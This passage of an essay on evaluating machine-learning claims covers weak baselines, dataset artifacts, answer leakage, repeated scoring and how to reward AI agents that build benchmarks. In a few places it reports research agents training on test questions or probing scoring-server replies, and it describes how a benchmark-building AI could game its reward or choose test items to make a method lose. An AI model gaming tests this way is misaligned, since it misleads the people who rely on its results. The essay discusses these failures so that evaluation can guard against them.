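On the bird images, a loss from 2006 beat every later one. On cars and products, the best newer losses were three to four points ahead, well outside the margin of error. So there had been some progress in 13 years, but far less than a doubling.

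Research on recommender systems had a similar problem. MovieLens 10M is a benchmark of ten million film ratings, scored by root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between predicted and real ratings. Matrix factorization, a standard simple method, describes each user and film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. Papers had listed one version with an error of 0.8197, among the worst on the benchmark, while five years of new methods had brought the best error down to 0.7634.

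Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, set up the old method carefully and got an error of 0.7633. When they added information about when people rated films and which films they had watched, an idea known for about a decade, the error fell to 0.7485. Two of the baselines were essentially the same method under different names, yet their previously published errors were 0.8256 and 0.803. A benchmark builder could look for contradictions like this before running any experiments.

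The usual safeguards had not helped. Many of the papers reported standard deviations, and one gave the neglected baseline a standard deviation of only 0.0004, but a proper set-up lowered that baseline's published error by 0.0564. A significance test measures how much results vary within one set-up, so it can't detect that the set-up is poor. Rerunning shared code can't detect this either. Tuning helps only if the search covers the right settings, and Rendle and colleagues suspect that experience with a method matters more. For example, a specialist may know to shuffle the data or stop training early without thinking it worth mentioning.

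They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, where competitors kept improving the old method. Competitors cut the error of plain matrix factorization from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same ratings, a larger improvement than the leading team's score made between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. They did this because the prize went to the lowest error, whatever the method. Researchers can seldom publish a better result for an old method. This contrast is probably the best historical argument for having a benchmark builder at all, since the builder could be rewarded for work that the publication system doesn't reward.

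Rendle and colleagues tuned only the old methods and took the new methods' scores from the papers. They accept that the new methods might also improve with more care. Their result therefore refutes the claimed improvement over matrix factorization, but it doesn't show that the new methods are worse.

### Simple models against complex ones

For long-term forecasting, researchers adapted the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, to predict quantities such as electricity use and road traffic hundreds of steps ahead. Their Transformers produced the whole forecast at once. The old baselines they compared against predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in to get the next, so errors accumulated in a way that no tuning could fix.

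Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that the advantage came from forecasting everything at once. They built about the simplest model that does this:

forecast = W × history

Here W is a table of weights learned from past data, so each future value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. They compared this model and two slight variations with five Transformers on nine datasets. The linear models usually had 20% to 50% less error than the best Transformer. For example, when predicting electricity use 96 hours ahead, the squared error was 0.140 for the linear approach and 0.193 for the best Transformer. On exchange rates, even repeating the last known value beat all five Transformers. On one dataset, one of the Transformers did roughly as well as the linear models.

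The result did not settle which forecasting methods are best. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that later methods were still not significantly better than linear ones, but also that linear models do poorly on signals with no regular cycle and on sets of series with different cycles. The nine datasets may therefore have suited linear models. Exposing a weak baseline had corrected a claim, but researchers went on using the same kind of test. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes a field still competing for small reductions in average error on a fixed set of benchmarks.

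The most disputed case comes from biology. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can't try every combination of changes, so they want to predict the results. For this kind of work, several groups have built foundation models, large neural networks trained on data from millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. For one test, they used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. Their baseline only adds:

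predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone

A baseline that simply adds the separate effects of two genes uses no data on pairs and can't predict any interaction between them, yet all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. In a second test, on single genes missing from the training data, none of the deep models evaluated consistently beat a prediction of the average response across the training set.

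To keep the comparison fair, the team asked the models' developers to check its code. When one group sent a correction that made its own model worse, the team kept the original version. It also found that some earlier comparisons had used baselines that were too easy to beat. The linear model in one foundation model's own evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any gene it had not been trained on. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, also beat the leading deep learning methods with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *Systema*, an evaluation covering ten datasets, predicting average effects did about as well as established methods.

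A later reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argues that the scoring was at fault. A good score should clearly separate an excellent prediction from an uninformative one. The reply used known good and bad predictions to check whether 13 measures did this on 14 datasets. Common measures, including mean squared error, often did not. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

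A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that the question is still open. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) introduces a model that beats several simple baselines, but finds that the additive baseline is competitive. In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), a trivial linear baseline outperforms every deep model tested on one widely used dataset.

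In a contest between AIs, a benchmark builder that could choose among 13 measures after seeing the results could often decide which method wins. The referee should therefore choose the measure before there are any results and check, as the reply in this dispute did, that it scores good predictions above poor ones.

The baseline also has to suit the claim. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a review from September 2026, recommends the additive model for claims about gene combinations, and an average or no-change prediction where effects are small. To test whether a neural network improves on a linear model, it recommends a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

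A baseline that loses on the original test can still win on new data. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a Transformer for predicting heart disease and compared it with logistic regression, a classic statistical method. The Transformer was more accurate on the original data (90% to 87%), but logistic regression was more accurate on patients from other sites (74% to 70%). A benchmark-building AI that only reran the published test would have confirmed the Transformer's advantage.

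### Handing the job to a language model

These checks took specialists a lot of work and came long after other researchers had started building on the claims. Ellington and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5 could do part of this checking quickly. The model got a description of the task, the training data and the test inputs without their answers. It could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores, without a graphics chip, internet access or pretrained models. A separate program scored the predictions. The researchers ran five independent attempts at each of 36 tasks, which ranged from predicting the solubility of molecules to estimating finger forces from neural recordings.

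They measured how much of a published method's advantage the automatic baseline recovered:

simple baseline strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

A trivial predictor learns almost nothing from the data, such as one that always gives the most common answer. Suppose the photographs fall into two equally common categories, so the trivial predictor gets 50%. If the published method gets 90% and an automatic baseline gets 88%, the baseline's strength is (88 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.95. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it equals the published method.

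Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5%, close to the figure in the example. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks were below 50%. All six involved raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made tables, although the model did well on several other tasks of that kind. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published score.

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Ellington and colleagues exclude these from the headline figures. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. In a real contest, a builder could presumably fix such bugs and try again.

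On another set of nine tasks, some of them among the 36, more computing helped a little. A single 30-minute attempt had a mean strength of 0.88, and allowing the script 150 minutes made no difference. Ten rounds of revision gave 0.92, and five hours of revision gave 0.96. With only nine tasks, none of these gains was statistically significant. Unlike the single attempts, the agents in the longer runs could also read documentation that often included the published score, so the extra computing may not explain the whole gain.

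The researchers also varied how much the model knew about each study:

| What the model received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract, all training data | 0.83 |
| No paper, all training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract, half the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract, no training data | 0.17 |

Only the last of these differed significantly from the first. A builder could therefore work almost entirely from the data and ignore the proposer's account of why its method works, which would make the builder harder to mislead. But leaving out one detail can occasionally make a baseline much weaker. On the finger-force task, the typical baseline strength was 1.01 when the instructions asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Without that instruction it was 0.15, even with the full paper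 available.

### What a matching baseline can refute

If a simple model predicts as well as a new method, the claim that the new method predicts better is doubtful. Musgrave and colleagues point out that any explanation of why it predicts better is then doubtful too, because there is no longer a gain to explain. But a paper may also claim that its method is easier to interpret or that it revealed something about biology, and Ellington and colleagues say that matching the method's accuracy doesn't settle such claims. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest that interpretability can instead favor the simple model, since a doctor may reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in order to see how the model reaches its answer.

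The instructions asked for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one, and only the limits on time and hardware kept the models small. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A match can therefore mean that a quickly written neural network did as well as an elaborate one. That still undermines the claim that the elaborate design is better, but it doesn't show that deep learning is useless for the task.

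A high strength can also hide a worthwhile improvement. In the photograph example, going from 88% to 90% removes a sixth of the remaining errors, which could matter a great deal if 88% had been the best anyone could do. But a strength of 0.95 makes it look as if the new method contributed almost nothing. Strength also depends on the trivial predictor. If that had scored 80% instead of 50%, the same two accuracies would give a strength of 0.8.

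The measure is also too imprecise to separate 0.95 from 1 on a single task. The five attempts at a task typically differed by 0.10 from best to worst, which would be four percentage points in the example. The published score may also average over several ways of splitting the data, while the automatic baseline was tested on only one. It is safer to read the 12 matched tasks as a sign that many published advantages are small than as 12 individual refutations.

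In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the documentation Claude read included the published score it had to beat. The score does not reveal the test answers, and an audit of the scripts found no sign that any of them used it. But knowing the target could influence how ambitious a model Claude tries to build. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets in training. Testing a new claim from a research agent can avoid both problems if the referee withholds the score and the data is fresh, so a live contest could be a cleaner test than this study.

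As in the recommender study, the comparison used the published scores and did not rerun the deep learning methods. The sample was also limited, since every task came from an open-access article with public data in a prominent journal. Researchers who share their data may be more careful than those who don't, so baselines elsewhere could be even weaker, but the study can't show that.

A builder also has to avoid the mistake it is looking for. If it tries 20 baselines and submits the one with the best test score, it gains the same 0.9 points from luck that the proposer would have gained, and it could "refute" a method that is slightly better than anything it built. Ellington and colleagues avoided this by using validation scores when they tried picking one of the five attempts at each task. That raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.92, against 0.93 for the best attempt in hindsight. So a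 builder can get most of the benefit of many attempts without looking at the test. It should also have to declare how many attempts it made, as the proposer does.

The study's largest omission is large-scale training. It covered only prediction tasks that had a clear score and needed modest compute, whereas many of the claims that AI companies care about concern better ways to train large models. A baseline for such a claim may take as much compute as the method itself, and tuning it properly requires many such runs. Dahl and colleagues ran tens of thousands of tuning trials to establish baselines on eight training tasks, all far smaller than training a modern language model.

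## Faults in the test: artifacts, leaked answers and repeated scoring

A well-tuned baseline doesn't help if the test is faulty, because both methods' scores then reflect something other than the skill being tested. The dataset may contain accidental clues, or its answers may leak to the method in advance. Even a sound test becomes less useful if researchers use it so often that they end up fitting their methods to it. A benchmark builder can check for all three problems, although the usual check for accidental clues is less reliable than it looks.

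### Answering without the question

In natural-language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence called the hypothesis. It then decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To make SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed premises to paid online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

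In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier shouldn't be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from it, so it should have scored about the same as always guessing the most common label, which gets 34% to 35%. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

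The workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a premise quickly, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, since sleeping rules out most activities. For a neutral hypothesis they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment for the two dogs was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong clues to entailment.

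One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI. It scored 93.4% on the examples that a classifier given only half of each example had got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated such models, which seems right. Still, 72.7% is a respectable score on examples where the clues mostly point to a wrong answer. A model that relied only on the clues would have scored close to zero there, so this one had evidently learned something about inference. The clues inflated its overall score by an unknown amount.

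A builder can run the same check on almost any benchmark by withholding a part of each item that ought to be essential. *OmniVCBench* (2026) asks questions about figures in biology papers. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-5.6-sol got 57.3% right with the figures and 34.7% without them, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model trained to guess from the question and the answer options got 87.78% on one set of questions about medical images without seeing the images. Neither result proves that the questions contain accidental clues, because a written case history may be enough for a diagnosis, and GPT-5.6-sol may know the biology or remember the papers. Either way, a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

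In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to separate harmless from harmful guessing. Three language models see only the answer options, pick one, and guess what the question was. If they reconstruct the question correctly, they have more or less answered it as intended. The tool reports a shortcut only if they pick the right answer but guess a different question. Its best judge agreed with people on 82% of a sample of items, compared with the 64% that would come from calling every item sound.

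### Deleting the easy items

Deleting every item that a model can answer blind removes some artifacts but can introduce others, as Gururangan and colleagues noted early on. If a builder deletes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in the other two categories and becomes a clue to those instead.

A larger problem is that the repair works only against the model that did the checking. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, began with 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, in eight random orders. It picked the right option all eight times on 1,419 questions, where guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining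 questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6, also seeing only the options, scored 51.5%.

The options explain how this is possible. One correct option says that a child under 14 may carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various", which is not the law's wording. A model can use real knowledge of Ukrainian law to recognize the genuine phrase without answering the question. After Ovcharov corrected for habits such as always choosing A, only four of 18 models that took no part in the filtering kept a sizeable advantage. A builder that tried its test only on the other 14 would have concluded that the exam didn't have this fault.

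Rewriting the wrong options didn't help either. Blind accuracy fell to 16.8%, which is far enough below chance to be a clue itself. LEXam, another legal benchmark, avoided the problem by using options that only point to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), and blind models scored at chance.

Weak checkers can mislead in the same way. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a model of about 500 million parameters that learned to answer questions from three popular benchmarks using the options alone. The model learned nothing on benchmarks with ten options per question, but the paper gives examples of questions from one of them whose options clearly give away the answer. A builder should therefore run the blind test with the strongest models it can get, and the referee should repeat the test when stronger ones appear.

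An AI builder also has its own writing habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on those written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Checking the items one by one would have missed this fault, because it exists only in the collection as a whole. The two researchers agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones. Today's models may vary their wording more, but the hypothesis-only check is easy enough to run anyway.

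### A test for a suspected shortcut

Hiding the premise can't expose a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models accepted any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. Such a model would predict that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor." To test this, they built HANS, which covers three versions of the shortcut: reusing the premise's words in any order, copying an unbroken run of words, and copying a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. They used templates to generate 10,000 sentence pairs for each version, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them.

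The test covered four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the shortcut works. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT did somewhat better on certain patterns, reaching 39% on one, but scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence just swapped the subject and object of the first.

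MultiNLI's training data favored the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and 261 that contradict it. When they added HANS-like examples to the training data, the failures became less severe.

HANS is a good model for a builder to copy. It tests whether a system gets its score by using a specific shortcut, and it includes pairs where the shortcut works, so a system can't pass by rejecting everything. The proposer can also learn from a failure what to fix. But somebody has to think of the shortcut first.

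### Examples written to fool a model

Researchers can also let people find the weaknesses by trial and error. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), each worker got a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A current model immediately predicted the label. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked each example that had fooled the model. After each round the team trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and started again. Confirmed model errors made up 18.3% of examples in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied texts.

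*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public platform with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Between a third and 44% of the collected examples produced confirmed model errors. Both projects were meant to produce a benchmark that would get harder as models improved.

The main objection to such a test is that it may measure the weaknesses of the one model that people were trying to fool. The published scores give this objection some support. After training on the same data, BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI and RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 92.6%. On the first adversarial round, which targeted BERT, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 47.6%. BERT's zero was inevitable because the test contained only examples it had got wrong, but the gap between the models grew from about one point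 to nearly 48. On the second round, which targeted RoBERTa, the original BERT scored higher, 28.9% to 19.3%. Nie and colleagues point out that the second round used several versions of RoBERTa in rotation, so the workers must have found weaknesses common to that kind of model. They may well be right, but the round still isn't a fair comparison between RoBERTa and any other model.

A builder that sees the proposer's method before choosing the test could do this deliberately. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs, and the new loss gets 900 right while the old loss gets 870. The builder keeps only the 100 that the new loss gets wrong. If the old loss gets 20 of those right, the builder can report that the old loss wins by 20% to 0%, even though every photograph is genuine and every label is correct.

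*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that this kind of selection also gives proposers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the targeted model, rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the items that would expose its own mistakes. Selection can also remove whole skills from the test if the targeted model has already mastered them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that annotators may concentrate on a few of the targeted model's quirks.

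Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models and four datasets. They used each model in turn to filter out the items that were easy for it, then ranked all 18 on what was left. The order changed with the choice of filter. Each model dropped several places when it was used as the filter, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. On MultiNLI, where most models normally scored between 80% and 90%, none got above 45% after filtering with the strongest one. With scores in such a narrow range, a few items could change the order.

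The filters also favored items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these are probably hard, and others are ambiguous or mislabelled. This may be the study's most worrying result for a contest between AIs, because a builder that looks for items models get wrong can collect bad labels without intending to.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They suggest targeting a mix of model designs and scoring every system on the latest round, all earlier rounds and a good conventional test. They concede that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. Phang and colleagues recommend leaving the targeted model out when measuring how hard the test is. In the contest, the simplest safeguard is probably to have the builder commit to its photographs before it sees which ones either method gets wrong. The builder can still use its knowledge of the method to decide what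 kind of photograph to look for, as the HANS researchers did.

### Answers that leak

A test can leak its answers even when its wording contains no clues. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes cases from more than a decade of machine-learning competitions at Kaggle. In one, entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organizers had hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organizers had processed the files one category at a time without resetting the timestamps, so a file's creation time revealed its category. They had also matched the average and spread of the artificial signals to those of the real background, but they used different numerical precision for the signals and the background, and the tiny difference that remained was enough to tell them apart.

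In another competition, organizers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, and teams found they could use the order of one to improve their results on the other. In a third, on predicting earthquakes, a research paper had already described and graphed the test data. Careful professionals ran all of these competitions, so a benchmark-building AI will probably make similar mistakes. It could catch some of them by extending the blind test to a model that sees only file sizes, timestamps and the order of the items. If that model beats chance, information about the answers has leaked.

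The problem extends to other sciences. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) covers research that uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, for example about how predictable people's lives are, and reports that the same errors recur across disciplines. It also cites evidence that findings that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that hold up. It proposes a checklist of 32 items to report, with a section on leakage. A referee could require the same items from both sides, although a checklist depends on people or agents filling it in honestly.

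Leaks to language models usually come through the web. Balepur and colleagues' tool searches the web for each question together with its answer, and a language model judges whether any result contains the same item. By this measure, 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is online. The true share may be higher, because the tool's main weakness was missing copies that people could find. Across the 12 benchmarks they examined, models tended to be more accurate on items with copies online. Memorization is the likely reason, though widely copied questions may also be easier. With research agents, the leak can happen during the experiment, as when agents in PostTrainBench trained on test questions.

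Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. This would rule out most published benchmarks. The builder also needs to try its test on a few solvers before handing it in, and if those solvers run on another company's servers, the test would count as leaked before the contest begins. The builder could avoid this by using only solvers on the referee's own machines, but the strongest models, which it most needs for the blind test, are often not available that way.

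### Looking at the score too often

Even if nothing leaks and the referee announces only scores, each score reveals a little about the answers. If an agent changes its predictions on ten photographs and its score rises, the changes fixed more errors than they introduced. The agent can keep them without having learned anything about photographs in general.

How much damage this does depends on whether the agent chooses its methods before or after it sees the scores. Let k be the number of methods tested and n the number of test items. The largest error among the k scores, meaning the difference between a method's score and its true accuracy, grows roughly as follows:

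methods fixed in advance: error ≈ √(log k / n)

methods chosen after seeing earlier scores, worst case: error ≈ √(k / n)

With 1,000 methods and 10,000 items, the first formula gives an error of about 2.6 percentage points and the second gives about 32. Both leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows, not its exact size. For methods fixed in advance, a standard inequality gives a firmer figure, with all 1,000 scores within 2.3 points of their true values at 95% confidence. For a single method the figure is 1.4 points, so testing 999 more adds less than one point to the margin of error.

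*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an agent can inflate its score by adapting to earlier scores. On a test with two possible answers per item, the attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. Each list it keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 items, the final entry would score about 57% on the test but 50% on new items, because it has learned nothing. That seven-point error is well short of 32, but the attack is crude.

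The Ladder addresses repeated scoring by limiting what the leaderboard reveals. When a contestant submits a new entry, the referee announces its score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the referee repeats the previous best. A contestant who submits random variations therefore learns almost nothing, because each success raises the score to beat and makes another lucky success less likely. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the attacker's score became badly inflated on the ordinary leaderboard but stayed within the range that chance would explain on the Ladder.

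In the most practical version, the margin depends on how often the two entries differ. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the items, then for similar entries

margin ≈ √(d / n)

With d at 7% and 10,000 photographs, a new method must beat the old best by about a quarter of a percentage point before its score appears. In the original version, which has a fixed margin, the worst-case error grows as the cube root of (log k)/n, or about nine percentage points in the example, again without constants. This guarantee is weaker than the one for methods fixed in advance, but it holds however the contestant chooses its entries.

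The rule is vulnerable to contestants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research agents often work in groups and share what they find, so a referee should count all of a proposer's agents as one contestant. The Ladder also limits only what contestants can learn from their scores, so it would not have stopped the agents in the weak-to-strong study from using dataset artifacts.

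### Why benchmarks worked anyway

In practice, people seem to have overfitted much less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt replayed a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Their rule gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet. Thousands of papers had reused its test images, but when researchers collected a new set, the models' ranking was remarkably consistent with the old one, as Sculley and colleagues recount, though their scores were lower. Some of the same researchers later found much the same when they compared scores on Kaggle's public leaderboards with scores on the hidden data that decided the prizes.

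Moritz Hardt, who helped devise the Ladder, builds a more general argument on results like these in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Benchmarks guided a decade of real progress in image recognition, even though researchers put their test sets on the internet. According to statistical theory, the test sets should have been locked away, and publishing them should have made the benchmarks fail. Hardt attributes their success to the stability of the rankings. *The Ladder* suggests this may be partly because a researcher who uses the test only to check whether the latest method clearly beats the previous best is unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

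This is good evidence against the view that a much-used test is worthless, but it applies less well to research agents. The rankings that survived mostly covered models of very different quality, built by people over several years, whereas an agent often claims a gain of a point or two. Even in the photograph competition, only the eighth and ninth of the top ten entries differed significantly from the winner after a correction for the number of comparisons. Agents can also try hundreds of variations in a few days, and some have looked for answers in the scoring server's replies, which is closer to the attack than to ordinary research.

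Language models have been trained on different amounts of material like the test. To correct for this, Hardt recommends training them all on the same task data before comparing them. A referee could do this for a small model, but it would be expensive for a large one and impossible for one whose owner doesn't allow further training. Hardt also worries that many language model benchmarks combine scores from a wide range of tasks, because adding a weak model to the comparison can then change the order of the strongest ones.

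### Fresh, hidden tests

Sculley and colleagues would abandon fixed benchmarks and rely on competitions, where many teams attempt a new task at the same time and nobody has seen the test. The most secure kind uses answers that don't exist until the entries are in. In one competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organizers waited months for the results. In another, entrants submitted models that repair reported faults in real software. The organizers froze the models for three months, then tested them on faults that people had reported in the meantime.

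All the authors work or have worked at Kaggle, which belongs to Google, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that other researchers can't reproduce a result on a test that has to stay secret or that the organizers use only once. The leaks they describe also happened in competitions. Still, the argument for fresh data is strong on leakage and repeated scoring, because no earlier leak can contain an answer that didn't exist at the time, and an agent can't adapt to a test that each method takes only once.

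The format also fits the contest between proposer and builder, since the proposer already has to freeze its code before the builder responds. But an agent that produces several methods a day can't wait three months after each one, so a referee might use an older test for everyday feedback and keep fresh data for the most important claims. Bowman and Dahl suggest that people do something similar, using a conventional benchmark regularly and holding an adversarial competition occasionally.

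Fresh data doesn't remove artifacts, however, because new photographs of boats will mostly have blue water behind them too. Fresh tests also tend to be small, which makes small improvements hard to confirm. Bowman and Dahl estimate that confirming an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, and confirming one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Suppose the builder collects 500 new photographs and the model trained with the new loss scores two points higher. If exactly one of the two models is right on 7% of the photographs, the standard error of that lead is 1.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 5,000 photographs the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, but the builder then has to find and correctly label ten times as many photographs for every round.

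## How AI agents build benchmarks, and what they should be rewarded for

Finding and labelling 5,000 new photographs for every round would take people a long time, so it makes sense to give the job to an AI. But the AI will build whatever kind of test it is rewarded for, and some obvious rewards lead to useless tests. Researchers have compared several rewards in a related setting, where one model writes practice tasks for another. The most detailed experiment with an AI that builds whole benchmarks is AutoBenchmark, which Li and colleagues at Meta published in October 2026 in the same paper as HackBench.

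### Three possible rewards

Let p be the share of attempts in which a solver gets a task right. The simplest reward for the builder is the solver's failure rate, 1 − p. A task that the solver gets right 30% of the time earns the builder 0.7. A task with no correct answer earns the maximum of 1, so the builder does best by writing impossible tasks.

Another option is to reward the builder with p(1 − p), which is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The builder no longer gains from impossible tasks, but it can still earn the maximum from tasks where the solver has to guess between two answers. For example, if a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, p is 0.5.

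The builder could also be paid for the gap between two solvers, one of which is known to be stronger. The blurred photograph then earns nothing, because both solvers guess equally well. The table compares the three rewards on some invented tasks, with p as the strong solver's success rate:

| Task | Weak solver | Strong solver | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Strong − weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
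| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sound, fairly hard | 20% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Sound, very hard | 0% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Only the gap ranks the fairly hard task first. But it gives little reward for the very hard task, and a benchmark needs some very hard tasks to stay useful as models improve. A builder can also inflate the gap by asking for obscure facts that only the stronger model has memorized, or by demanding an awkward answer format that confuses the weaker one. The test then separates the two solvers for reasons unrelated to the skill it is supposed to measure.

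Luck can also produce a gap between the solvers. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system that writes training examples and tries them on a strong and a weak solver. One of its rules accepts a task if most of the strong solver's attempts are right and most of the weak solver's are wrong. If both solvers are guessing between two answers, the task still passes about a quarter of the time. A builder that wrote enough such tasks could fill a benchmark with them, so the referee should have both solvers attempt the accepted tasks again.

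### What happened when researchers tried them

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, had one language model play both roles. As the builder, it read a passage from one of 20,000 documents and wrote a question whose answer was in the passage. As the solver, it answered the question eight times without seeing the passage. The builder earned most for questions that the solver got right half the time:

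reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

A question earns a reward of 1 if the solver answers it correctly in four of eight attempts, and 0.82 if it does so in two. A question that the solver never gets right still earns 0.04, while a badly formed question loses 0.1.

The builder learned to write harder questions. Early in training, it used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far away an alien star must be if a moon of a given size exactly covers it. When Liu, Jin and colleagues gave a fixed solver questions from successively later versions of the builder, the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%.

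They also trained the same small model with other rewards, including 1 − p, which they attribute to an earlier system called Absolute Zero. These are the average scores on separate benchmarks:

| Reward for the builder | Math | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| 1 − p | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| 1 if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, otherwise 0 | 48.6 | 31.6 |
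| Highest when half the solver's answers agree | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| Highest when half the solver's answers are right | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Rewarding the builder for questions with even odds of being solved worked best. But a reward of 1 − p still produced about three-quarters of that gain in math and two-fifths in general reasoning, which is surprising for a reward that favors impossible questions. Requiring every answer to come from a real passage probably helped by making impossible questions harder to write. The experiment also measured how well the questions trained a model, which doesn't establish that they would make a good benchmark.

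Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, found a way to pay for a gap without a second model. Their builder writes a small game as a computer program, together with a hint. The solver plays with and without the hint:

gap = average score with the hint − average score without it

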